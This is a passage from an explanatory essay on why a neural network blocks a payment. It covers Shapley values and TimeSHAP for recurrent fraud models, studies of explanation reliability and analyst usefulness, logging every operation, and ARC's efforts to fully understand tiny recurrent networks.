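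For example, the hand-worked CNN gives a score of −3.5 when all five unusual inputs are set to their ordinary values. Restoring the actual values one at a time, in any order, brings the score back to 2.5. The Shapley value of an input is the average amount that restoring it adds to the score, taken over all 120 possible orders.

Restoring the fifth amount, a₅, before a₃ raises the largest jump from 0 to 3. Restoring it after a₃ raises the jump only from 2 to 3. Each happens in half of the orders, so a₅ gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2. In the same way, a₃ gets (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Filter D adds 3 points once d₄ and at least one of its neighbours are back. The flag d₄ completes a pair unless it is the first of the three flags to be restored, so it gets 2/3 × 3 = 2. The flag d₃ completes a pair only when the flags are restored in the order d₄, d₃, d₅, which is one of six possible orders, so it gets 1/6 × 3 = 0.5.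 By the same reasoning, d₅ also gets 0.5. The five values add up to 6, the difference between the two scores.

In general, if v(S) is the score when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have baseline values, the Shapley value of input i among n inputs is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

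| Input | Shapley value (score) | Shapley value (decision) | If we reset only this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₃ | 1 | 0.12 | block |
| a₅ | 2 | 0.12 | block |
| d₃ | 0.5 | 0.12 | block |
| d₄ | 2 | 0.53 | pass |
| d₅ | 0.5 | 0.12 | block |

The fifth amount and the fourth flag both have a Shapley value of 2, but only the flag passes the but-for test on its own. The but-for test changes one input and leaves the rest as they actually were. The jump in a₃ therefore remains when a₅ is removed, and the score falls by only 1. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which a₃ is still at its ordinary value and a₅ adds 3 to the score, although the customer never had such a history.

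The two answers also concern different outcomes, since the Shapley values divide the score and the but-for test is about the decision. We can apply the same averaging to the decision by counting a block as 1 and a pass as 0, which gives the third column of the table. The tie disappears, and the fourth flag gets more than half the total. The other four inputs get equal shares, as they did under Halpern's measure of responsibility. But attribution methods nearly always divide the score, partly because it contains more information than a yes-or-no decision.

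Shapley values can also divide the score among whole payments. The fifth payment then gets 2.5 of the 6 points (42%), more than any other payment, even though no change to it could have prevented the block.

### How TimeSHAP works

Feedzai's data contained about 20 million events. Roughly 70% were logins, 20% were transactions and 10% were what the company calls enrollments, such as changing a password or logging in from a new device. The network scores only the transactions. On test data it caught 79.9% of the fraud and raised false alarms on 0.89% of the honest cases.

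Earlier users of SHAP on recurrent networks often froze the hidden state and varied only the current event. This amounts to giving the latest event all the credit, because the past can't change. One could also treat the whole hidden state as one extra input, but then the customer learns only that "something earlier" mattered. TimeSHAP instead changes events anywhere in the history and runs the network again from the start:

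1. Construct a baseline event by averaging each input variable over the training data.
2. Group old events. Starting at the latest event and moving backwards, split the history into an older and a more recent block, and compute the Shapley values of the two blocks, which takes four runs of the network. Stop as soon as the older block's value is below 0.025, and treat that block as a single event from then on.
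3. Create up to 32,000 versions of the history, with a different combination of events replaced by the baseline event in each, and score them all.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the score from which events are intact. Versions in which almost all or almost none of the events are intact count most. With the right weighting, the fitted coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values.

The same procedure works for input variables, for example by replacing the location throughout the history. It also works for single cells, such as the amount of one payment, after further grouping to limit their number.

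### Two blocked accounts

Bento and colleagues describe one account, Sequence B, with 286 events and a score of 0.84. These were its last five events:

| Position | Event | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| four steps earlier | settings change | 0.48 |
| three steps earlier | login | 0.049 |
| two steps earlier | transaction | 0.089 |
| one step earlier | transaction | 0.24 |
| scored payment | transaction | 0.001 |

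The payment that the network was scoring contributed almost nothing, and a change to the account's settings contributed more than half. Changing the settings, logging in and then transferring money is a pattern that fraud analysts know well. The location of these events also didn't match the account's history. Bento and colleagues conclude that the network had enough evidence to detect a stolen account before the last payment arrived.

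That story is plausible and much shorter than a complete record of 286 GRU steps. The five values add up to 0.859, slightly more than the score, so the other 281 events together must have lowered it a little.

But the table doesn't show what would have happened without the settings change. The score would not necessarily fall by 0.48, from 0.84 to 0.36. In the hand-worked network, the fifth amount had a value of 2, but removing it lowered the output by only 1. The last payment's 0.001 is also an average, so the payment may have made no difference in any combination of events, or it may have raised the score in some and lowered it in others. To find out whether the settings change was a but-for cause, one would replace it, run the network once and compare the result with the threshold. Bento and colleagues don't report such a run.

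Another account, Sequence A, had 47 events and a score of 0.57. The latest payment got 0.36, mostly because its amount was unusually large, and a transaction four steps earlier got 0.17. The three logins between them hardly mattered. The latest payment also came from an internet address belonging to a cloud hosting company, which Feedzai's experts considered suspicious.

Across all accounts where the network flagged something, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average. The share was about 63% in Sequence A and almost zero in Sequence B, so the average is a poor guide to any one customer's case. Events more than five steps back contributed about zero on average, although some between five and 20 steps back had large values.

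Averaging also showed that the customer's age ranked third among the input variables, just behind the type of event. Bento and colleagues then audited the network for bias and found that its false alarm rates were higher for older customers. They mention that elderly people fall victim to fraud more often, which may be why the network came to rely on age. That would not make the higher rates fair to older customers whose legitimate payments the bank blocks.

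### Repeating the explanation

The median history had about 139 events, which gives 2¹³⁹ ≈ 7 × 10⁴¹ combinations, and TimeSHAP tries 32,000 of them. Such a small fraction can still give good results, just as a poll of a thousand people can be accurate in a very large country. A better test than the size of the fraction is whether the results stay the same when we draw another sample.

Bento and colleagues ran TimeSHAP ten times and divided the standard deviation of the results by their mean. This ratio was 1.71 without grouping old events and 0.98 with the grouping they chose. At a ratio of 0.98, an event with a mean value of 0.10 would often come out near 0 or near 0.2. Values close to zero inflate the ratio, so the 0.48 in Sequence B probably varies less than this. After grouping, 58% of the histories were short enough to compute the Shapley values exactly, without sampling. Those values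 should not vary at all, so the values for longer histories presumably vary more than the average suggests.

Grouping more events lowered the ratio further, to 0.68, but gave less detail. Grouping can also hide important events, because a group's value may be near zero when one old event strongly raises the score and another strongly lowers it.

In an April 2026 preprint, *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz trained several models on 590,540 online card payments. For each model, they ranked the input variables by SHAP importance on 30 random samples of 200 payments. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the 30 rankings was 0.99 for boosted trees but only 0.50 for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

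However, the 30 samples contain different payments. If a network relies on the location for one payment and on the amount for another, its rankings will vary between samples even if every explanation is perfect. The test measures how consistent the overall ranking is, but the customer needs to know whether the explanation of her own payment would change if the bank computed it twice.

Uddin and Aziz also used an explainer that calculates exact Shapley values for the boosted trees but one that approximates them for the LSTM, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.50 may come from the models, the explainers or both. Their tests of whether the top-ranked variables mattered are also hard to interpret. Keeping only the LSTM's five top variables gave 0.4949 on their measure, which they call close to chance, yet the boosted trees got 0.5000 on the same test. With ten variables the LSTM's result was slightly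 negative, which is impossible for the quantity they name. They don't state how many payments the LSTM reads at a time, so it's unclear how similar it is to Feedzai's network.

Their most useful result for our question is a smaller one, from applying two SHAP explainers to the same LSTM and the same 200 payments. The two rankings had a correlation of just 0.49. Both explainers are supposed to estimate the same kind of quantity, so a bank could change its explanations substantially by switching software. These are again overall rankings, but it's hard to see how they could differ so much if the explanations of single payments agreed.

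### Events that could not have happened

Even stable Shapley values depend on the baseline. TimeSHAP's baseline event is an average of logins, transactions and settings changes, but no customer can do something that is 70% login and 20% transaction. When TimeSHAP replaces some events and leaves others, the customer's age changes to the average age and back partway through the history.

In sequence B, the most important single cell, with a value of 0.274, was the *transaction type* of the *settings change*. Only transactions have a transaction type, so the cell presumably held a placeholder. Replacing it with an average value produces an event that is partly a settings change and partly a payment, and nearly a third of the score is attributed to the difference between the placeholder and the average. The network may have used the placeholder to recognise settings changes, which would be sensible,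 but an explanation that cited the transaction type of a password change would mean nothing to the customer.

Networks can behave strangely on inputs unlike any in their training. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested attribution methods on networks for which they knew the right answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a hidden state of one number, to pick out two numbers from a sequence and subtract the second from the first. A good attribution should give all the credit to those two numbers.

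Arras and colleagues first tried occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero and records how much the output changes. In the subtraction task, occlusion gave only 25% of the credit to the right two numbers. In a similar task with addition, where the order doesn't matter, it gave them almost 100%. They suspect that occlusion failed at subtraction because the LSTMs had always received two relevant numbers in training, never just one. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network from the output, without changing the inputs. One version of it gave 99% of the credit to the right numbers in the subtraction task, though three other versions did badly. Arras and colleagues did not test SHAP, but TimeSHAP also replaces inputs and could fail for the same reason.

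Nobody knows the right attribution for real data, so researchers mostly use deletion tests. They remove the inputs with the highest attributions and check how much the output or the error changes. *TempShap* (2026) lists such scores among the standard measures. On four datasets, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) found that removing the cells its own method ranked highest did more damage than removing those TimeSHAP ranked highest. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (2025) reported faithfulness scores for TimeSHAP between 0.378 and 0.937, depending on the dataset. None of these datasets was about fraud. Deletion tests also usually replace inputs with averages, so they have the same problem they are meant to detect.

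An explanation of an account takeover should have jumps in its attributions, because events such as a password change are sudden. Some critics object that attributions jump too much from one moment to the next. *NVExplain* (2026) calls a TimeSHAP map of weather data noisy, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) finds that a SHAP method for neural networks gives incoherent results over time on sequential data. The objection is fair for temperatures or brain waves, which mostly change gradually.

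### Two networks with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, describe a problem that more sampling cannot fix. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

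Suppose two networks, P and Q, each take only the payment amount as input, with a baseline of 1 and an actual value of 5. In P, the score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 4 at the actual amount. In Q, it rises from 0 to 6 at an amount of 3, then falls to 4 at the actual amount. By completeness, the amount's attribution is 4 − 0 = 4 in both networks. But a slightly smaller payment would lower the score in P and raise it in Q, so a customer who knows only that her amount "contributed 4" can't tell whether paying slightly less would have lowered her score.

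Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible in general for networks that can represent such bent lines, such as ReLU networks. For any two ways the score might respond to small changes in an input, there are two networks that respond in these ways and have the same attribution for that input. Anyone who tries to infer the response from the attribution alone can therefore do no better than guessing. A bank that turned the top of a SHAP list into reason codes for customers could mislead them about what to change.

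The theorem covers the worst case, and its proof uses specially constructed networks. The result might not hold for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP did about as well as random guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying the inputs to which the output was sensitive. On simple tabular data, methods based only on the network's behaviour near the actual input could do better. None of the networks was recurrent, and a GRU computes smooth functions rather than piecewise linear ones, though it can approximate them closely.

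They recommend deciding which question to answer and then running the network on changed inputs, which takes little compute for a blocked payment. An attribution answers a different question, which is how to divide among the inputs the difference between the network's output for this history and its output for a baseline.

### Whether explanations help fraud analysts

Feedzai researchers also tested explanations on the people who would use them. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline real payments for which a deployed model's prediction was uncertain. Half of the payments were fraudulent. The model was a kind of random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the experiment did not directly test explanations of recurrent networks.

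With only the payment data, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took 60 seconds per payment. When they also saw the model's score, they took 45 seconds but were right only 51% of the time, close to chance. When they were also given explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, their accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

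Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, and measured how much revenue wrong decisions would cost. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random input variables and the other listing obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the IP address.

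| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| payment data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| data and score | 8.9% | 51 |
| data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
| data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| data, score and random variables | 9.0% | 56 |
| data, score and irrelevant variables | 9.7% | 62 |

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each case passed on. No real explanation significantly reduced the losses compared with the score alone, and together they made the analysts slower. The random explanations did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. (They did notice that something was wrong with the placebos, and rated the information as much poorer.)

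The ranking of the methods is weak evidence because there were only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order. They saw SHAP before the other explanations and the placebos last, by which time they may have learnt to ignore explanations. Still, the result is discouraging, and Uddin and Aziz list the lack of any test with analysts as a limitation of their own study.

But it doesn't show that the explanations were false. The analysts had to decide whether a payment was fraud, whereas SHAP explains how the model arrived at its score. The analysts could already see the payment data, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model used the same signals they did. If so, an explanation that identified those signals would be correct but give the analysts no new information.

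### What the attributions did find

Defenders of attribution can cite Bento and colleagues' findings as evidence that attributions are not just noise. TimeSHAP picked out a pattern of events that fraud analysts recognise from many stolen accounts. It drew attention to the customers' age, and the audit found a real difference in false alarms by age. It also gave two input variables a value of exactly zero in every history, and the researchers checked the raw data and found that both were constant.

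The audit is more convincing evidence than the patterns that experts recognised, because it compared false alarm rates directly, without using Shapley values. Experts' recognition of a pattern shows only that an explanation is plausible, and the analysts in the experiments felt surer without deciding better. The audit could have been done without TimeSHAP, but somebody would have had to think of checking age. It doesn't prove that the age variable caused the difference in false alarm rates, since older customers may differ in other ways, such as how often they log in.

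The finding on age also comes from averaging over many customers, which cancels out much of the random sampling error that remains in a single customer's explanation. For Sequence B, the bank would do better to treat the 0.48 as a suggestion about where to look. It could replace the settings change with an ordinary login, leave the other 285 events as they were, and see whether the score falls below the threshold.

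## Recording every operation, tested on very small recurrent networks

Shapley values for a long payment history are estimates, and they depend on a baseline that somebody has to choose. The bank could avoid both problems by logging every arithmetic operation behind the blocked payment and giving the log to an investigator. For a network of realistic size, nobody could read the log. Some recurrent networks are small enough for a person to read the whole log in under an hour, but researchers still can't fully explain how these networks work.

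### How long the record is

A filter that covers w payments and reads v numbers from each has w × v weights. A convolutional layer applies each of its F filters at each of the T positions in the history, so it needs

T × w × v × F

multiplications. Suppose a bank's CNN reads 200 payments with 64 input variables each and has three layers of 128 filters, all five payments wide. (Zeros at both ends of the history give every layer 200 positions.) The first layer needs 200 × 5 × 64 × 128 = 8,192,000 multiplications. The other two each read 128 numbers per position instead of 64, so they need 16,384,000 each. That makes 40.96 million, not counting the last step from these results to the score. An investigator who read one multiplication per second, day and night, would finish after 474 days.

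A GRU computes three weighted sums per event for each number in its hidden state, one each for z, r and the proposal c. Each sum has a weight for every input variable and for every number in the old hidden state. With H numbers in the hidden state, the GRU needs

3 × H × (v + H)

multiplications per event. For H = 128 and v = 64 this is 73,728. An account with one event a day for half a year has 182 events, which makes about 13.4 million multiplications, or 155 days of reading. (Mixing the old state with the proposal adds about half a percent.)

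Computers do this work in a fraction of a second and can easily store the results. Storing them is unnecessary, because anyone with the 12,800 input numbers, the roughly 205,000 parameters and a short program can regenerate all 41 million lines.

### What a bank can do with it

An auditor who repeats the recorded operations will get the same score. The record has to include the order of the additions, because computers round their results and the order can change the last digits. If the recorded operations lead from the recorded inputs to the score, nothing else went into it. The bank could show a regulator that no employee had put the customer on a blacklist and that no extra rule had raised the scores of people in her postcode. The network's weights can still disadvantage a postcode, though, and nobody would notice that by reading the multiplications.

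The record also helps to locate errors. Suppose the customer paid 740 Czech crowns, about 30 euros, but the currency conversion failed and the network received 740 euros. The wrong amount would be among the first lines of the record, and "we misread the currency" would explain the decision better than any account of the filters. Software errors also show up in the record, as lines whose results don't match their inputs.

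Finally, the record determines exactly how the score responds to small changes in the inputs. For a CNN with ReLU and pooling, it gives an exact local formula like the one we worked out by hand for the small network. A GRU has no such formula because σ and tanh are curved, but we can still calculate the slope of the score with respect to each input.

### What is missing from it

A typical line of the record might be 0.731 × (−0.264) = −0.193. A reader cannot tell from the line whether 0.731 represents a jump in amounts, a new phone or some mixture of the two that has no name.

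The record also covers only one input. To learn what the network would have done with a much smaller payment, we need another run, which has its own record. Sometimes the first record already contains the answer, as with the smaller jump that the pooling step discarded in the hand-worked CNN. But with 41 million lines, nobody would know which of the discarded numbers to check.

The record also doesn't explain why training produced the value 0.731. Someone could record the training too, but even for the Fraud Detection Handbook's small CNN, computing the scores during training took about 35 billion multiplications, which would take over 1,100 years to read at one per second.

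*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes simulating a model from decomposing it. A person can *simulate* a model if they can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. They can *decompose* it if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The length of the record rules out only simulation. A large bank's accounts contain millions of entries, too many to add up by hand, but an accountant can explain any balance by following a few of them because each entry means something. Lipton also pointed out that a weighted sum with a huge number of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so the type of model alone doesn't determine which is easier to follow.

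### A microprocessor with every transistor on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether a complete record of a machine's activity, together with the freedom to intervene anywhere, is enough to find out how the machine works. They studied a chip, the MOS 6502, as if it were a brain. The chip ran early Apple and Atari computers, and engineers know exactly how it works, so the findings could be checked. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could observe every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain.

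One of their experiments disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. The chip's transistors form general parts such as adders, and a given game may happen to need a part that the others don't, so some of the 385 looked like "Donkey Kong transistors" even though the chip has no transistors specific to a game.

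These results are correct by the interventionist account. Each transistor whose removal stops Donkey Kong is a but-for cause of the game starting, and there are well over a thousand of them. The list doesn't help anyone understand the chip, because it leaves out what the transistors do together. Jonas and Kording also tried other methods from neuroscience, such as looking for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen and for patterns shared by many transistors. They found plenty of structure, some of which matched real signals such as the chip's clock, but did not recover how the chip processes information.

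The failure of these methods in the study doesn't mean the chip is impossible to understand. Its designers built it from parts with specific functions, so someone who looked for adders and memory cells would have learned more about it than someone who disabled one transistor at a time. Nobody designed the inside of a trained network, so it may not contain such parts.

### A network with two units

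In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain how neural networks behave, published *AlgZoo*, a better test for our purposes. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC studied most are RNNs that read a sequence of random numbers and must give the position of the second-largest one. They use ReLU and have no biases. Unlike in fraud detection, the right answer is always known.

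ARC built the simplest example by hand. Its hidden state has two numbers, or units, which we can call A and B. Both start at 0, and for each input x the network computes

new A = ReLU(−A + B + x)

new B = ReLU(A − B − x)

After the last input, the output for "first position" is A − B and the output for "second position" is B − A. The network's answer is the position with the larger output.

If the inputs are 3 and 1, then after the 3, A is 3 and B is ReLU(−3) = 0, so the state is (3, 0). After the 1, A is ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and B is ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2, so the state is (0, 2). The outputs are −2 and 2, so the network chooses the second position, which is correct because 1 is the second-largest of the two numbers.

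This mechanism works for any two numbers. After the first input, A − B equals that input, because A stores positive numbers and B stores negative ones with the sign removed. After the second input, A is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, B is the amount by which the first exceeds the second, and one of them is always zero. So the network chose the second position because the first number was larger by 2, and it would have chosen the first position if the first number had been below 1 instead of 3. This is a complete causal explanation of the decision, and the same explanation, with different numbers, applies to every other decision this network can make.

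### Understanding ten parameters region by region

Training produces less tidy weights. ARC's trained version of the two-unit network has 10 parameters and gives about one wrong answer in 13,000. ARC explained this network by dividing all possible pairs of inputs into linear regions, which are sets of inputs for which the same ReLUs are on (above zero). Within a region, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

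An invented example shows how this works. Replace the weights −1 and +1 between the units with −0.8 and +1.2, and halve the output weights. Let the first number, x₀, be positive, and let d be the second output minus the first, so that the network chooses the second position when d is positive. There are three regions:

| Second number x₁ | Units on at the end | d |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.8x₀ | B | 1.2x₀ − x₁ |
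| between 0.8x₀ and 1.2x₀ | A and B | 2x₀ − 2x₁ |
| above 1.2x₀ | A | 0.8x₀ − x₁ |

The right answer is "second position" whenever x₀ is larger than x₁, so d should ideally be a multiple of x₀ − x₁. In two of the regions it isn't, but its sign is still correct. If x₁ is below 0.8x₀, then 1.2x₀ − x₁ is positive, and if x₁ is above 1.2x₀, then 0.8x₀ − x₁ is negative. The two coefficients have to match only in the middle region, where x₀ and x₁ are close together.

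The trained network has the same structure, with three regions for a positive first number and three for a negative one. ARC found that in the two middle regions the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048. A mismatch of that size would turn 2x₀ − 2x₁ into roughly 2x₀ − 2.001x₁, which gives the wrong sign for inputs such as 1 and 0.9998. If each pair of inputs is plotted as a point on a plane, the mistakes lie in two thin wedges along the diagonal. The error rate is the fraction of the full circle that these wedges take up together, about 1 part in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000. ARC calculated this rate from the weights in a handful of steps, whereas estimating it by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

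ARC also measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation relies on. One bit is as surprising as correctly calling one coin toss. The explanation relies on the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four, which account for 14 bits. Another 4 bits come from which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions, and about 22 come from the two close matches in the middle. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly close to how much training had to get right for the network to work so well, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

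### Why regions multiply

The two units can each be on or off at both steps, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, of which only six ever occur. Larger networks have far more. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) writes one step of a recurrent network in a form that makes the reason visible:

zₜ₊₁ = (A + W D(cₜ)) zₜ + h

Here zₜ is the hidden state, A and W are tables of weights, h holds the biases, and cₜ lists which ReLUs are on (1) or off (0). The table D(cₜ) removes the contributions of ReLUs that are off. For a given list, the step is an ordinary weighted sum, but each list gives a different one. The network applies ReLU to only 50 of its 100 units, a design meant to keep such networks interpretable, but this still allows 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible lists per step.

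The number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. Feeding its output back into the same function gives a curve that rises and falls twice and has four pieces. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces, and after 182 rounds, one for each event in our half-year account, there are about 6 × 10⁵⁴. A single layer of twenty ReLUs, as many as the ten rounds use, can produce at most 21 pieces from the same x.

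These are upper limits, and a trained network may have far fewer regions. But ARC points out that for much deeper networks, a list of regions would take far more bits than the weights, so it would no longer count as understanding the network.

ARC's next network has 4 units and 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, ARC needed a shortcut, so it used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions to check. The invented two-unit network has an exact symmetry. If we reverse the signs of both inputs, A and B swap roles and d changes sign, so the three regions for negative first numbers need no separate analysis. The four-unit network's symmetries aren't exact, so relying on them introduces errors. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network but is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis still led to a handmade version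 that is right 99.99% of the time.

### Sixteen units

The network that defeated ARC has 16 units and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It needs 2,880 multiplications per sequence, which would take 48 minutes to read at one per second. A patient person could therefore simulate it in a morning, which makes it quite transparent by Lipton's first standard. But 16 ReLUs over ten steps have up to 2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations of on and off. Many of these can't occur (after the first number, only two are possible, one for positive numbers and one for negative), but too many remain to check one by one.

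So ARC looked for features, and found some. After rescaling, a few units have weights close to 0, 1 or −1 and depend almost entirely on each other. Units 2 and 4, for example, approximately compute

new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

The table shows what four of the units would do with the inputs 2, 3 and 1 if their weights were exactly 0, 1 and −1.

| Unit | After 2 | After 3 | After 1 | What it computes |
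|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | the largest number before the latest one |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | how far the latest number exceeds all earlier ones |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | how far the latest number falls short of the largest |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | the same, ignoring the number just before the latest |

These are real features with simple descriptions. If the inputs were payments, unit 4 would measure how much a new payment exceeded the customer's previous largest, which an investigator could easily explain to the customer. Units like unit 6 are useful because, when the number they ignore is the largest, the largest of the rest is the second-largest. In the table, unit 6 happens to ignore the 3, and adding its value of 1 to the latest number, also 1, gives 2, the second-largest. Unit 1 does the same but ignores the number two places before the latest.

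ARC identified these five units but got stuck on the other 11, most of which have strong connections to many others. It built a 22-unit network by hand, using the idea of leaving out one number at a time, and this network is right 99% of the time. However, most units of the trained network don't correspond to units of the handmade one, so the handmade network doesn't show how the trained network does the task. ARC also had no way to track the errors from treating weights like 0.97 as 1, which matter more for the more complex units.

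### Explaining the accuracy and explaining one answer

The bank's customer is asking for less than the explanation ARC failed to find. For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its overall performance by reasoning from the weights, without assuming that it will behave on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. For the 432-parameter network, this estimate would have to be close to 95.3%, and at least as accurate as one from running the network on random sequences with the same amount of computing. Identifying five units doesn't provide such an estimate, so ARC calls its own explanation incomplete.

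We can explain a single answer without any of this. A given sequence of ten numbers produces just one of the 10⁴⁸ combinations, and we know which ReLUs were on, so we have an exact formula with ten coefficients for each output. We can also find but-for causes by changing any of the numbers and running the network again, and ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets to test.

When the network is right, we can also explain its choice easily without looking inside it, by saying that it chose position four because the fourth number was the second-largest. This explanation isn't available for the roughly one sequence in 21 that the network gets wrong. The customer whose honest payment the bank blocked also wants a mistake explained, and the reasons why the network is usually right don't explain it.

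Success by ARC's standard might not provide an answer either, because someone could derive the 95.3% from the weights through a long calculation without identifying any feature a person could name. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

### Later attempts on the 432-parameter network

Two readers attempted the challenge in the replies to *AlgZoo*. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the signals they receive from the previous step are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how many steps ago the largest number arrived. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% for some subsets. The reader had only partly worked out how the network's own weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position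 of the second-largest number, which it has to output.

Martin Keane got further with an experiment in which he set all inputs except the two largest to zero. The network's accuracy rose to 100%. (Presumably the two largest were positive, since a zero would otherwise outrank them.) In our terms, the smaller numbers are together a but-for cause of the network's mistakes, at least when the alternative is setting them to zero. This short explanation of why the network gets a particular sequence wrong is correct and requires no understanding of the units. But it doesn't show how the smaller numbers interfere, or which of them did so in a given case.

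Keane also disabled units and found that removing almost any of them badly reduced accuracy. This is a reason not to dismiss the 11 unexplained units, but as with the transistors, it doesn't show what they do. He sorted the units into comparators, "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", with units 2, 4 and 9 as special cases, and admitted that his description was long and involved some hand waving.

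In his later, more specific account, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights translate its angle into a position. Since the network has to report the position of the second-largest number and not the largest, it also has to register which of the two came first. It does this through a smaller shift in the hidden state, about a quarter the size of the main movement, which favours the later position if the largest number came first and the earlier position if the largest number came second.

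Keane also noticed that the pattern of active ReLUs stays quite stable once a large number has arrived. He could therefore merge the remaining steps into one table of weights for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Ten positions give 90 such pairs, far fewer than 10⁴⁸. This is still unwieldy as an explanation of the whole network, because 90 tables of 16 × 16 weights contain 23,040 numbers, while the network has only 432 parameters. But only one table matters for a single sequence, and two or three dimensions capture most of its effect on the outputs. However, the calculation includes only the two largest numbers, so it leaves out the ones that cause the mistakes.

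Another commenter asked whether Keane could use his account to estimate the network's accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that he was getting close and shared his code, but he wasn't sure he had "exactly followed the brief". The replies don't include an estimate of the network's accuracy.

ARC has since made progress mainly on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of layered ReLU networks with random weights, without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than random trials for the same amount of computing, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth as much. But it relies on the weights being random and ignores the kind of structure that training introduces. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports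 some progress on trained networks with two layers. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that there isn't yet "a single non-trivial problem" for which the group fully understands how to find such structure and use it in an estimate.

ARC's executive director nevertheless thinks that explanations exist. In *Returning to ARC*, he says neural networks are very likely no different in kind from the other computations that mathematicians and physicists have learnt to explain, "just quantitatively more complex". But he puts the chance that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network at "less than 50-50".

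## Two larger networks whose inner workings were partly explained

ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters, but other researchers have explained parts of networks thousands of times larger. They looked for features that a person can name, rather than trying to calculate a network's accuracy. They worked out from the weights how the network computes those features, then changed the network to see whether it behaved as predicted. This kind of explanation is closer to what a customer needs when she asks why the bank blocked her payment.

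### Curve detectors in an image network

InceptionV1 is a CNN that sorts photographs into categories, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog. It has about 10,000 units, each of which is a filter followed by ReLU. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that most of these units respond to something a person can describe, and that this makes the weights connecting them understandable too. They most closely studied a family of ten units in the fifth layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation.

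A curve detector is hard to tell from, say, a clock detector, since clocks are full of curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran several tests in *Curve Detectors*. They had software adjust an image step by step to make a unit's output as large as possible, and it produced curves every time, even when they rewarded variety. They rotated photographs that activated one unit, and as that unit's output fell, the output of the next unit in the family rose. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a unit's output to 24 standard deviations above its average.

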